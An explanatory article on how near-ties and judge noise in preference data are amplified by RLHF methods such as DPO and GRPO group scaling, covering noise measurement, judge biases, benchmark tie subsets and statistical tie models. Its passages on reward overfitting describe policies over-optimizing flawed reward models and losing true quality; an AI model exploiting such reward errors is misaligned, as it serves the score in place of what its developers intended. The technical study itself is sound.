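# Near-ties in judged quality and the training methods that treat them as decisive

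## How a judgment of quality becomes a training update

Companies that build language and image models usually train them in stages. A model first learns to imitate a large body of existing text or pictures. Later, it produces several outputs for the same request, a judge rates or compares them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the better ones more likely. The judge can be a person, a language model instructed to grade, or a reward model, which is a network trained on comparisons so that it can give any output a numerical score. When the judgments originally come from people, researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

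All these judges are noisy. The same judge may score the same output differently on a second reading, and two judges of the same kind often disagree. If two outputs differ in judged quality by less than this noise, they are a near-tie, and their order carries little information. Several common training methods keep the order and discard the size of the difference, so a near-tie can push the model as hard as a choice between a good output and a bad one. The size can be lost when someone records only which output was preferred, and again when the algorithm rescales scores just before the update.

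### A summary, a score and an update

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a first date, a bicycle trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. A labeler has to choose between one model's summary, which mentions that the two met a few days ago and asks what to bring, and another, which leaves out the meeting but mentions the cycling and his nerves.

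The team fitted a reward model to tens of thousands of such choices. They took a model that could already summarize and added a final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a post and its summary. Then they trained the policy, which is the model under training seen as a probability distribution over outputs, where π(y|x) is the probability that it writes output y when given prompt x. The policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) changed the policy's parameters to raise the expected score. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

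PPO maximized the raw score minus a penalty, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], calculated for each summary, where π_ref is the model before this stage and β sets the penalty's strength. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero when they agree and grows as the policy moves away. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a popular open-source training library, sets β to zero by default, and its documentation describes leaving the penalty out as common practice.

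The algorithm also needs to know whether a score is good for the prompt in question, since a 6 may be poor for an easy post and excellent for a confusing one. It therefore compares each reward with a baseline. The result is the advantage, the number that says how strongly the update makes an output more or less likely. In simplified form, each sampled output contributes

A(y) × ∇ log π(y|x)

to the update, where ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way. Apart from the KL penalty, the judge's opinion reaches the policy only through A.

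### What a preference label leaves out

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance that one output beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.08 gives the higher-scoring response a 52% chance, and a gap of about 4.6 gives it a 99% chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all pairs, where r_w is the winner's score and r_l is the loser's.

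In this model, the second gap is more than fifty times the first, but the usual record of a comparison doesn't include the size of the gap. Suppose that 52 of 100 judges would prefer summary A to summary B, and that 99 of 100 would prefer C to D. If one judge looks at each pair, the likely entries are "A is better" and "C is better", and nothing in them distinguishes the near-tie from the clear preference. If the first pair had gone to one of the other 48 judges, the entry would have been "B is better", with the same apparent certainty.

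Real data contain both extremes. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) highlights two pairs from the OpenAI summaries, each judged by 22 people. The vote was 11 to 11 on a pair about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip, and 22 to 0 on a pair about dating a married man. If only one person had judged each pair, both would have been recorded as having a winner.

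Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, though two labelers agreed only 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Labelers also rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. The researchers used these ratings to select cleaner data for choosing among reward models, but the reward model's loss function included only which option won. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects to such fixed labels because they do not show how much a person prefers one stretch of an agent's behavior to another, and proposes letting people enter any value between 0 and 1 instead.

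Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already used a partial remedy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They let people answer that two clips were equally good, and recorded that answer as half a vote for each. Enough labels can also recover some of the lost information about how large a difference is. A hundred votes on the A–B pair would show the narrow margin, and a reward model trained on many similar pairs with conflicting labels can learn a small gap for all of them. This averaging depends on the amount and variety of data, and it does not help a method that acts on each label separately.

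Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes the labels straight to the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same goal, high reward with a KL penalty. The policy that best meets that goal has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

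r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between outputs for the same prompt, the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

L_DPO = −log σ(d), with d = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

The quantity d is the reward margin, here the gap in score that the policy implies. The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to σ(−d). At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so d is zero and every pair, including A–B and C–D, has the same weight of one half. Over many independent labels, the updates for A and B would nearly cancel, leaving 4% of the full update, compared with 98% for C and D, but with only one label per pair, nothing cancels. As Chen,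 Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the original method has no way to record a tie, and the developers of Meta's Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses.

### Four scores, one set of advantages

A judge that gives numerical scores can distinguish a near-tie, such as 7.01 and 7.00, from a large gap, such as 8 and 2. Whether this distinction affects the policy's update depends on how the algorithm computes the advantage.

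Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to make PPO cheaper. PPO normally gets its baseline from a second network, often about as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs from the current policy (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*), scores them all, and uses the group's average as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a step known as group scaling:

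A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε).

The original formula has no ε. Programmers add this small constant when they implement it.

Now suppose two prompts have four outputs each. The judge gives the first prompt's outputs almost identical scores, while its scores for the second prompt's outputs range from bad to good.

| | Near-tied group | Widely spread group |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 7.00, 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
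| Mean | 7.015 | 5 |
| Reward minus mean | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0112 | 2.236 |
| Advantage | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The gaps in the second group are 200 times as large, but the advantages are the same. Leaving ε aside, multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the advantages. Some software, including the open-source training library verl, computes the standard deviation using the number of outputs minus one instead of the number of outputs. With verl, the advantages are near ±1.16 and ±0.39, again the same for both groups.

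In a group of more than two outputs, the advantages keep some information about the relative size of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 2, 2.1, 2.2 and 8 give the last output a much larger advantage than the others. With two outputs, the advantages show only which reward was higher. Each reward lies half the gap from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores were 7.00 and 7.01 or 2 and 8.

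Equal advantages do not guarantee equal changes to the policy, because the gradient also depends on the outputs and on how probable they already were. But the scores enter the update through the advantages, which no longer reflect the factor of 200. The samples in a GRPO group also all come from one policy, and in the summarization project such samples were the hardest to compare. The researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy.

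### Why designers wanted updates without a scale

Subtracting the group mean follows naturally from the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues show that a reward model's predicted preferences do not change when every score for a given prompt is shifted by the same amount. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore cannot be compared with a score of 5 on another. *DeepSeekMath* gives much the same reason for presenting group-relative advantages as a good fit for reward models. Dividing by a standard deviation needs a further argument.

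One argument is that rewards come in different units. A language model may grade from 1 to 10, a program that checks answers may return 0 or 1, and a reward model returns numbers on its own scale. A step size that suits one of these could be far too large or too small for another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) met this problem when training agents to play video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They regarded the scale of a reward model trained only on comparisons as arbitrary. Because reinforcement learning with deep networks "is very sensitive to the reward scale", they rescaled the model's outputs every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by trial. Strictly, the Bradley-Terry model does fix the unit, since a gap of 4.6 means that about 99 judges in 100 would prefer the higher-scored option. But if the labels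 contain no errors, as with the simulated judge in most of the Atari experiments, the fit keeps improving as the gaps grow without limit. The unit then depends on how long the reward model trained and under what constraints. Hugging Face similarly warns users who switch off the division that the size of the updates will depend directly on the raw reward scale.

Scores also vary more on some prompts than on others. If one prompt gets scores from 2 to 8 and another from 6.8 to 7.2, unscaled updates will come mostly from the first, even if the smaller differences on the second are real and worth learning. Scaling each prompt's scores separately keeps the first from dominating. This practice predates GRPO and is not limited to text. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on image generators, notes that practitioners rarely use raw rewards and describes normalizing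 them with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt.

These two arguments support different remedies. A common divisor, like the one Ibarz and colleagues used, is enough to correct for arbitrary units, and it leaves a near-tie 200 times smaller than a wide gap. Only the difference in spread between prompts is a reason to use a separate divisor for each group, and this assumes that a narrow spread reflects real differences on a compressed scale. If the spread is mostly judge noise, dividing by it enlarges the noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left the division out for this reason in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*.

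### The small constant in the denominator

Adding ε to the denominator shrinks the advantages of groups with a small spread, but in practice ε is far too small for this to help. The default in verl is 0.000001, and the code describes it as a "small value to avoid division by zero". ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module* has the same default. If all four outputs score exactly 7, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so without ε the computer would have to divide zero by zero. With ε, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect, which is the right result for an exact tie.

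For the near-tied group in the table, the constant ε changes the top advantage only from 1.3416 to 1.3415. To halve the advantages, ε would have to equal the group's standard deviation, about 0.011, which is roughly eleven thousand times the default. The default has a noticeable effect only when scores differ by around a millionth, which is about twice the smallest difference that the common 32-bit number format can store for scores near 7.

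Other safeguards also catch only exact ties. The function for normalizing advantages in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* skips samples whose standard deviation is zero, and Hugging Face's trainer logs the share of samples with zero spread, described there as cases where all answers are correct or all are incorrect. This is adequate for right-or-wrong rewards, because near-ties cannot occur. If one answer in a group of 64 differs from the rest, the standard deviation is about 0.12. Graded scores can differ by much less. If a judge gives one essay 7.00 and the next 7.01, the scores pass all of these checks, and the two essays receive advantages of −1 and +1.

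## Measuring which score differences mean anything

Whether scores of 7.00 and 7.01 are a near-tie depends on how noisy the judge is. A simple model is enough to estimate the noise:

reward = quality + error.

Quality is the score an output deserves, and error is what one reading adds to or subtracts from that score. Suppose for now that errors average zero and are independent of quality. Then the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the rewards is the variance of quality plus the variance of the error.

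Take a judge whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Comparing two scores brings in two errors, so the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28. The judge puts the outputs in the wrong order with probability

P(wrong order) = Φ(−gap / 0.28),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A true gap of 0.5 comes out reversed about 4% of the time and a gap of 0.1 about 36%. For a gap of 0.01 the figure is 49%, practically a coin toss.

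### Scoring the same outputs again

Repeating the judgment measures the noise directly. A developer can sample some groups of outputs from the policy, score every output five times with the settings that training will use, and compute the variance of each output's five scores. The average of these variances estimates the noise variance. With a hundred outputs, the estimated noise standard deviation has a standard error of about 3.5%.

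Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of single scores within a group gives the variance due to quality. Suppose single scores in a typical group have a standard deviation of 0.25, and repeated scores of the same output have a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance due to quality is then 0.0625 − 0.04 = 0.0225, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15. Quality therefore accounts for 36% of the variance in single scores, and noise for the other 64%.

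When a judge picks the better of two outputs, the repeat should also swap their order, because many language models favor one position. Suppose A wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, these results average to a quality gap of 0.22, or a 55% win rate. Half the difference between them, 0.63, is the effect of coming first, which is nearly three times the quality gap. A developer who always showed A first would record a 70% win rate instead of 55%.

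Repeated judgments by one person don't show how that person differs from other people, so the procedure also needs to use different judges. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% on Anthropic-HH, a public set of comparisons between chatbot replies. If every pair were equally hard, that rate would mean that people split about 75 to 25 on each one. With numerical scores, some of the disagreement is only leniency, since one person may give a 7 where another gives a 6. Leniency cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, but only if the same person scored every output in the group.

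The question put to judges also affects how closely they agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts, five for each category of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs, with ties allowed. Their rankings agreed better when they came from pairs: Kendall's W, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. The correlation between rankings from two halves of the experts was also higher for pairs, at 0.836 against 0.757. On each quality dimension, each expert compared a painting about 24 times but rated it only once, which by itself would favor the pairs. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments.

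### How often noise flips an advantage

An error in a score does most harm when it turns a positive advantage into a negative one, because the update then makes a better-than-average output less likely. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked out how often this happens in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, a study of models that plan trips for several travelers with conflicting wishes. They assume independent, bell-shaped errors with variance σ². GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which includes a share of each output's own error, so the noise left in an output's distance from the mean has variance σ²(1 − 1/G) in a group of G outputs. If the output's true quality lies one standard deviation from the group's mean, then

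P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of true quality within the group divided by σ².

In a group of eight, the sign is right 78% of the time when the SNR is 0.5, 86% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 4. The group described earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for quality and 0.2 for noise, has an SNR of 0.56. Training would push about one in five of its outputs at that distance from the mean in the wrong direction. If the standard deviation of true quality were only 0.02, the sign would be right 54% of the time. Group scaling cannot fix this, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign.

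Zheng and colleagues regard these figures as a best case. Most outputs are within one standard deviation of the mean, and at half a standard deviation, an SNR of 1 gives the right sign only 70% of the time. They also list correlated errors as one reason why practice is worse, although an error shared equally by all outputs for a prompt would cancel when the mean is subtracted. A more serious problem for the formula is that a judge's errors may not be random.

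### Errors that stay the same

Repeated scoring reveals only errors that vary from one scoring to the next. As Wang and colleagues point out, an ordinary reward model gives a response the same score every time, so the measured noise would be zero. Their alternative samples a new score at each call from a learned distribution, which they checked against repeated human annotations. Developers with an ordinary reward model can train several copies with different random seeds and compare their scores, but copies trained on the same data will share any errors they learned from it.

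A language model that always picks its most probable next word can be just as repeatable. To test for hidden errors, Zheng and colleagues rewrote each of 60 travel plans 55 times without changing its facts. They reordered the sections about individual travelers, moved evidence around, changed headings and formats, and paraphrased. They also submitted each original five times unchanged, and one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, gave each one the same score every time. But across rewrites of the same plan, its scores had a variance of about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 10 for medium- and high-quality plans with eight travelers. Changing only the order in which one three-person plan discussed the travelers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5.

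Across all three judges in the study, rewriting the better eight-traveler plans produced 2.6 times as much score variance as scoring the same text again. The variance from rewriting is more relevant to training, because the outputs in a group nearly always differ in wording. It was 1.10, a standard deviation of just over one point. By the sign formula, with that much noise, the chance of getting the right sign reaches 86% only if true quality also varies by about a point within a group of eight. The variance was much smaller on poor plans, probably because scores near the bottom of the scale have little room to move, so a developer should estimate noise separately for good and bad outputs.

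The test assumes that the rewrites are equally good. A language model did part of the rewriting, working from a structured record of each plan's facts. Some orders may still be clearer than others. If so, part of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality.

When such an error consistently favors one kind of output, it is a bias, and the model needs another term:

reward = quality + bias + error.

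Suppose a judge adds 0.3 to the longer of two equally good answers. Averaging a hundred scores shrinks the random error from 0.2 to 0.02 but leaves the 0.3 bias unchanged. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the average of many calls converges on the judge's expected weighting of the travelers' interests, which may differ from the one the designer intended. Over a long training run, random errors on different prompts largely cancel, but a bias shifts scores the same way every time. To detect a bias, a developer needs outputs whose relative quality is known from another source. If pairs are equal in quality and differ only in length, an unbiased judge should prefer the longer answer half the time.

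### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have several equally good answers, so no rewriting is needed to produce a tie. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a subset of 102 such prompts called Ties. The researchers wrote the prompts by hand, with some help from AI models, and checked the answers manually. For example, a request to name a color of the rainbow has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones.

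The score for the subset combines two requirements. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. Scores of 5.0 for "red", 4.8 for "green" and 1.0 for "brown" meet both. If "green" fell to 2.0, the order would still be correct, but "red" would be three points above "green", and "green" only one point above "brown". A policy trained on those scores could gain more by switching from "green" to "red" than by correcting "brown" to "green". Malik and colleagues want the incentive to answer correctly to be stronger than the incentive to give less varied correct answers.

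Small score gaps between right answers protect variety only if the training algorithm keeps them small. In a GRPO group with scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0, the advantages are 0.76, 0.65 and −1.41, so "red" and "green" are reinforced almost equally. Once the policy has stopped giving wrong answers, a group may contain only the 5.0 and the 4.8. Their advantages are then +1 and −1, as they would be for any two unequal scores. A reward model can therefore do well on Ties and still produce small score differences that GRPO's group scaling enlarges.

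LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language-model judge from Contextual AI, had the highest Ties score among the leading models in the 2025 paper, at 90.6 out of 100. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall result on the benchmark, scored 81.2 on Ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2. Training data made a large difference. The best reward models that Malik and colleagues built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 and 56.0 when trained on each of two preference datasets alone, and 87.6 when trained on both. *ResponseRank* (2025) also reports gains on Ties and other subsets from training reward models with information about how strongly annotators agreed.

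Figures for newer judges are scarce. Two studies from 2026, *Beyond Rubrics* and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, use the rest of the benchmark but leave out Ties because its format does not fit their evaluations. It is also unclear how much a good Ties score helps a trained policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on other tasks, and the models' success was less closely related to their scores on Ties than to their scores on most of the other subsets. They explain that none of those tasks directly tests the skill that Ties measures.

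They also found that language models asked for ratings from 1 to 10 often gave several candidates the same rating. Coarse ratings turn many near-ties into exact ties, but they can also widen the gap in others, since impressions of 7.49 and 7.51 round to 7 and 8.

### When the answer key is drawn at random

Noise can also come from the human answers used as a reference. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied models that recommend films, books or music in reply to requests on Reddit. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, has the model write eight lists of 20 titles for each request and rewards each title that a human responder also named. Film requests had 5.3 responders on average, but each training example used only one responder's reply as the answer key. On film requests with at least two responders, 88% of the suggested titles came from only one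 person each. The same list could therefore score well or badly depending on whose reply the training example contained.

Li and colleagues took 500 training requests with at least two responders and sampled eight lists for each from a model with 2 billion parameters. The choice of responder accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages for films, 66% for books and 79% for music. In 55% of the film groups, all eight lists scored zero against the chosen responder, so the policy learned nothing from them. Scoring against all responders together left only 12% of groups without a signal. The 85% figure excludes requests with a single responder, but those supply only about 8% of the film training examples. All of this variance reflects differences in the responders' tastes, not mistakes.

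The researchers' remedy, ReMaRk, rewards a title if any of the responders named it. It samples each request equally often, whereas Rank-GRPO samples a request once per responder. ReMaRk keeps rewards at 0 or 1, partly because group scaling can magnify small fractional rewards. The main measure was recall, the share of a responder's titles that appear in the model's list. After 2,000 training steps, the 2-billion-parameter model's recall on films was 22.5% with ReMaRk and 21.0% with Rank-GRPO. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk scored 0.8 to 1.6 points higher than the better of two single-responder methods and matched that method's 2,000-step validation score in 25% to 53% as many steps.

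Pooling changes the goal as well as the noise, since a title that one person named now counts as much as one that everybody named. Another variant reduces only the noise by computing the advantages against each responder separately and averaging them, which leaves Rank-GRPO's expected update unchanged. This alone raised recall by 0.93 points. But when the researchers trained ReMaRk and Rank-GRPO until neither improved, the final difference was only 0.14 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for the 9-billion-parameter one, neither statistically significant. A lead of 0.83 points remained for a model of intermediate size. The random choice of responder seems mainly to have slowed learning, as expected if its errors cancel over time.

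Recall somewhat favors ReMaRk, because ReMaRk's reward counts the same kind of match. Li and colleagues therefore asked two language models to act as judges and compare lists without seeing the responders' titles. The judges preferred the 9-billion-parameter model's ReMaRk lists 56% and 58% of the time after 2,000 training steps. Pooling also raised recall by 3.7 points after 250 steps on ProtoQA, a set of commonsense questions each answered by about 100 people.

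### Small differences that are real

A small gap can still reflect a real difference. If A scores 0.1 higher than B on average over many readings, the difference is repeatable, and a developer who ignores it may lose information about quality. Averaging can recover small differences because the noise in the mean of k scores has a standard deviation of 0.2/√k. Detecting a gap one-fifth as large with the same reliability takes 25 times as many scores.

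| True gap | Wrong order with one score per output | Scores per output for a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 25 |
| 0.01 | 49% | 2,500 |

Votes follow the same square law. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analyzed data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. If δ is the distance between the true preference rate and 50%, then

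n ≈ 2.63/δ²

votes give a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. A 56% preference needs about 730 votes. The summaries that 52 of 100 judges would rank one way and 48 the other would need about 6,600. This is a best case, because Lee leaves out tied votes, which say nothing about direction.

Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes, the median δ was 0.32, and 26 votes are enough to detect a preference of that size. Lee attributes such wide margins partly to selection, since clear contests tend to attract more votes. Even so, 17.6% of these pairs had a δ of 0.10 or less. Detecting a δ of 0.10 takes about 260 votes, and the number rises steeply as δ shrinks. These δ values are averages over many prompts, but the formula also applies to two fixed outputs if each vote comes independently from the same population of judges.

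Few developers would pay for 6,600 votes on one pair of summaries, but they do not need to, because training can combine single votes on many similar pairs. This is the best argument for keeping near-ties in the data. However, a small bias also accumulates across those votes. When the true gap is 0.01, a bias of 0.02 toward the worse output reverses what the policy learns, and collecting more votes from the same judges only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

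Too few votes can also make a real difference look like a tie. Lee warns that an inconclusive comparison is not evidence that two models are equal. A result of 52 votes to 48 is compatible with a true preference from about 42% to 62%, and narrowing that range to five points on either side takes about 385 votes.

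## Recording ties and fitting a reward model to them

Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, includes two replies to someone who wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One asks what kind of running the person is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The labeler had to choose one and picked the first. Ten reward models trained on the dataset scored that reply higher by an average of only 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, cite such pairs as a reason to let judges report a tie.

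A developer can handle a pair like this in several ways:

| Method | Entry in the data | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force a choice | A wins | Every pair, and any slight lean the judge has | Any sign that the pair was close |
| Drop the pair | None | The clearer verdicts | Evidence that A and B are close |
| Split the win | Half a win each | Evidence of closeness | The difference between 100 ties and a 50–50 vote |
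| Label the tie | Tie | How often judges see no winner | The lean of a judge who calls a tie |
| Record strength | A slightly better | Direction and rough size | Consistency, if judges read "slightly" differently |

Judges use ties at very different rates. On Chatbot Arena, where users can call a draw, Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median rose to 21.1% for closely matched pairs, where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, report that 30–40% of all votes were draws in three datasets from the same site. Lee included only pairs with many votes, and most of those pairs were unevenly matched, which may explain part of the difference. Language models can call far fewer ties. When Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two of them whether the replies in each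 Anthropic-HH pair were equally good, Llama3-70b rated 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as equal and Qwen2-72b rated 3,553 as equal, or about 0.5% and 2%.

The estimated gap depends on how ties are counted. Suppose 45 judges prefer A, 35 prefer B and 20 call a tie. Dropping the ties gives A 56% of the votes and a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.25. Counting each tie as half a win, as Chatbot Arena's developers did, gives A 55% and a gap of 0.20. In Lee's data, counting ties as half-wins instead of dropping them cut the preference margin of a closely matched pair (the 10th percentile) from 0.133 to 0.105, which raises the number of votes needed to detect the margin by about 60%.

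The choice may matter less for a trained model. *RENEW* (2026), a method for training models that predict the results of actions, drops ties by default. The paper also tests labeling them 0.5 in three simulated tasks, with 10,000 labels and five runs each. In the puzzle game Sokoban, this lowered the error of a simpler method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised RENEW's from 0.078 to 0.085, and the margins of error overlapped in both cases. The judge was a program that reported a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error, so its ties were more clear-cut than human ones.

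### Why a single forced label leads to overfitting

Suppose that n judges must choose between A and B, and k of them prefer A. If d is the score gap, the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

L(d) = −k log σ(d) − (n − k) log σ(−d).

It is smallest where σ(d) = k/n, which means

d = log[k/(n − k)].

When votes on a pair split 52 to 48, the best-fitting gap d between the two rewards is log(52/48), or 0.08. With only one vote, no finite gap fits best, because the loss is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as the gap grows. It is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.01 at a gap of 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward ever greater certainty about a pair that one person judged once.

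A real reward model does not produce large gaps immediately, because similar pairs with opposite labels keep each other's gaps small. But if training passes over the data repeatedly, the model can memorize individual pairs and turn accidental labels into large gaps, which is called reward overfitting. Developers had already noticed that a reward model's loss on new comparisons could worsen after a single pass.

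*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gave an early analysis of the cause. In its example, option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 but only one of options 1 and 3. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, the best-fitting reward model places it infinitely far above option 1, regardless of the results of the other 1,000 comparisons, and a policy trained hard on those scores will always choose option 3.

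The same analysis explains why a short training run helps. If all scores start equal, one gradient step gives each option a score proportional to its wins minus its losses, so an option with a single win barely moves. Stopping there avoids the infinite gap but leaves the well-supported gaps underfitted.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained for longer but softened the labels. After each pass over the data, they moved every label part of the way toward the model's own prediction:

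new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(d).

Suppose a pair starts with a label of 1 and has a gap of 0.1 after the first pass. With β = 0.7, the value used in the paper's language experiments, the label drops to 0.67. The gap that best fits the label is now 0.70 instead of infinity. Pairs with plenty of evidence develop large gaps quickly, so their labels change less.

To test the method, the researchers relabeled the Anthropic-HH comparisons using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models, from 125 million to 3 billion parameters, on the new labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the smoothed models' loss on new comparisons kept falling. Policies trained with PPO against the ordinary reward models over-optimized, losing true reward within a few thousand steps, while true reward kept rising for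 those trained against the smoothed models.

The label errors in this experiment were purely random because the large model generated its verdicts from the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human preferences may also contribute to both problems. Smoothing would not remove a bias the model has learned, because its predictions share that bias. Another remedy is to collect new judgments. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* examines retraining the reward model on new feedback and then training the policy again. Over-optimization decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the preferences they were meant to capture.

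### Two models that give ties a probability

The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes. Statisticians extended it decades ago, and developers of reward models now use their formulas.

Rao and Kupper started in 1967 from the limits of perception. In their model, a judge perceives the true gap plus some random noise, and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold η. This gives

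P(A wins) = σ(d − η)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − η)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

Software usually uses the parameter ν = e^η instead of η. Two outputs of equal quality then tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so ν = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model and ν = 3 means they tie half the time.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a rule about choice: offering a tie should not change the odds of A winning against B, which stay at e^d. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, the square root of their product. Together these requirements give

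P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / [e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν]

P(tie) = 2ν / [e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν].

Here ν = 0 brings back the Bradley-Terry model, and ν = 1 makes equals tie half the time. Some authors absorb the 2 into ν, so the same setting appears as ν = 2 in Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Chen and colleagues used the half-tie setting for both models when they adapted DPO to ties. With that setting, the outcomes at three score gaps are:

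| Score gap | Outcome | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | A wins | 52.0% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| | Tie | – | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| | B wins | 48.0% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| 1 | A wins | 73.1% | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| | Tie | – | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| | B wins | 26.9% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| 4.6 | A wins | 99.0% | 97.1% | 82.6% |
| | Tie | – | 2.6% | 16.6% |
| | B wins | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

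Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's predict similar tie rates for close pairs, but their predictions diverge as the score gap grows. At a gap of 4.6, Davidson's model predicts one tie in six comparisons, and Rao and Kupper's predicts one in 39. A tie label on such a pair is therefore stronger evidence against the gap under Rao-Kupper. This is also true at moderate gaps. At a gap of 1, the gradient from one tie label pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.37 under Rao-Kupper and 0.12 under Davidson. Counting the tie as half a win for each side in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss gives 0.23.

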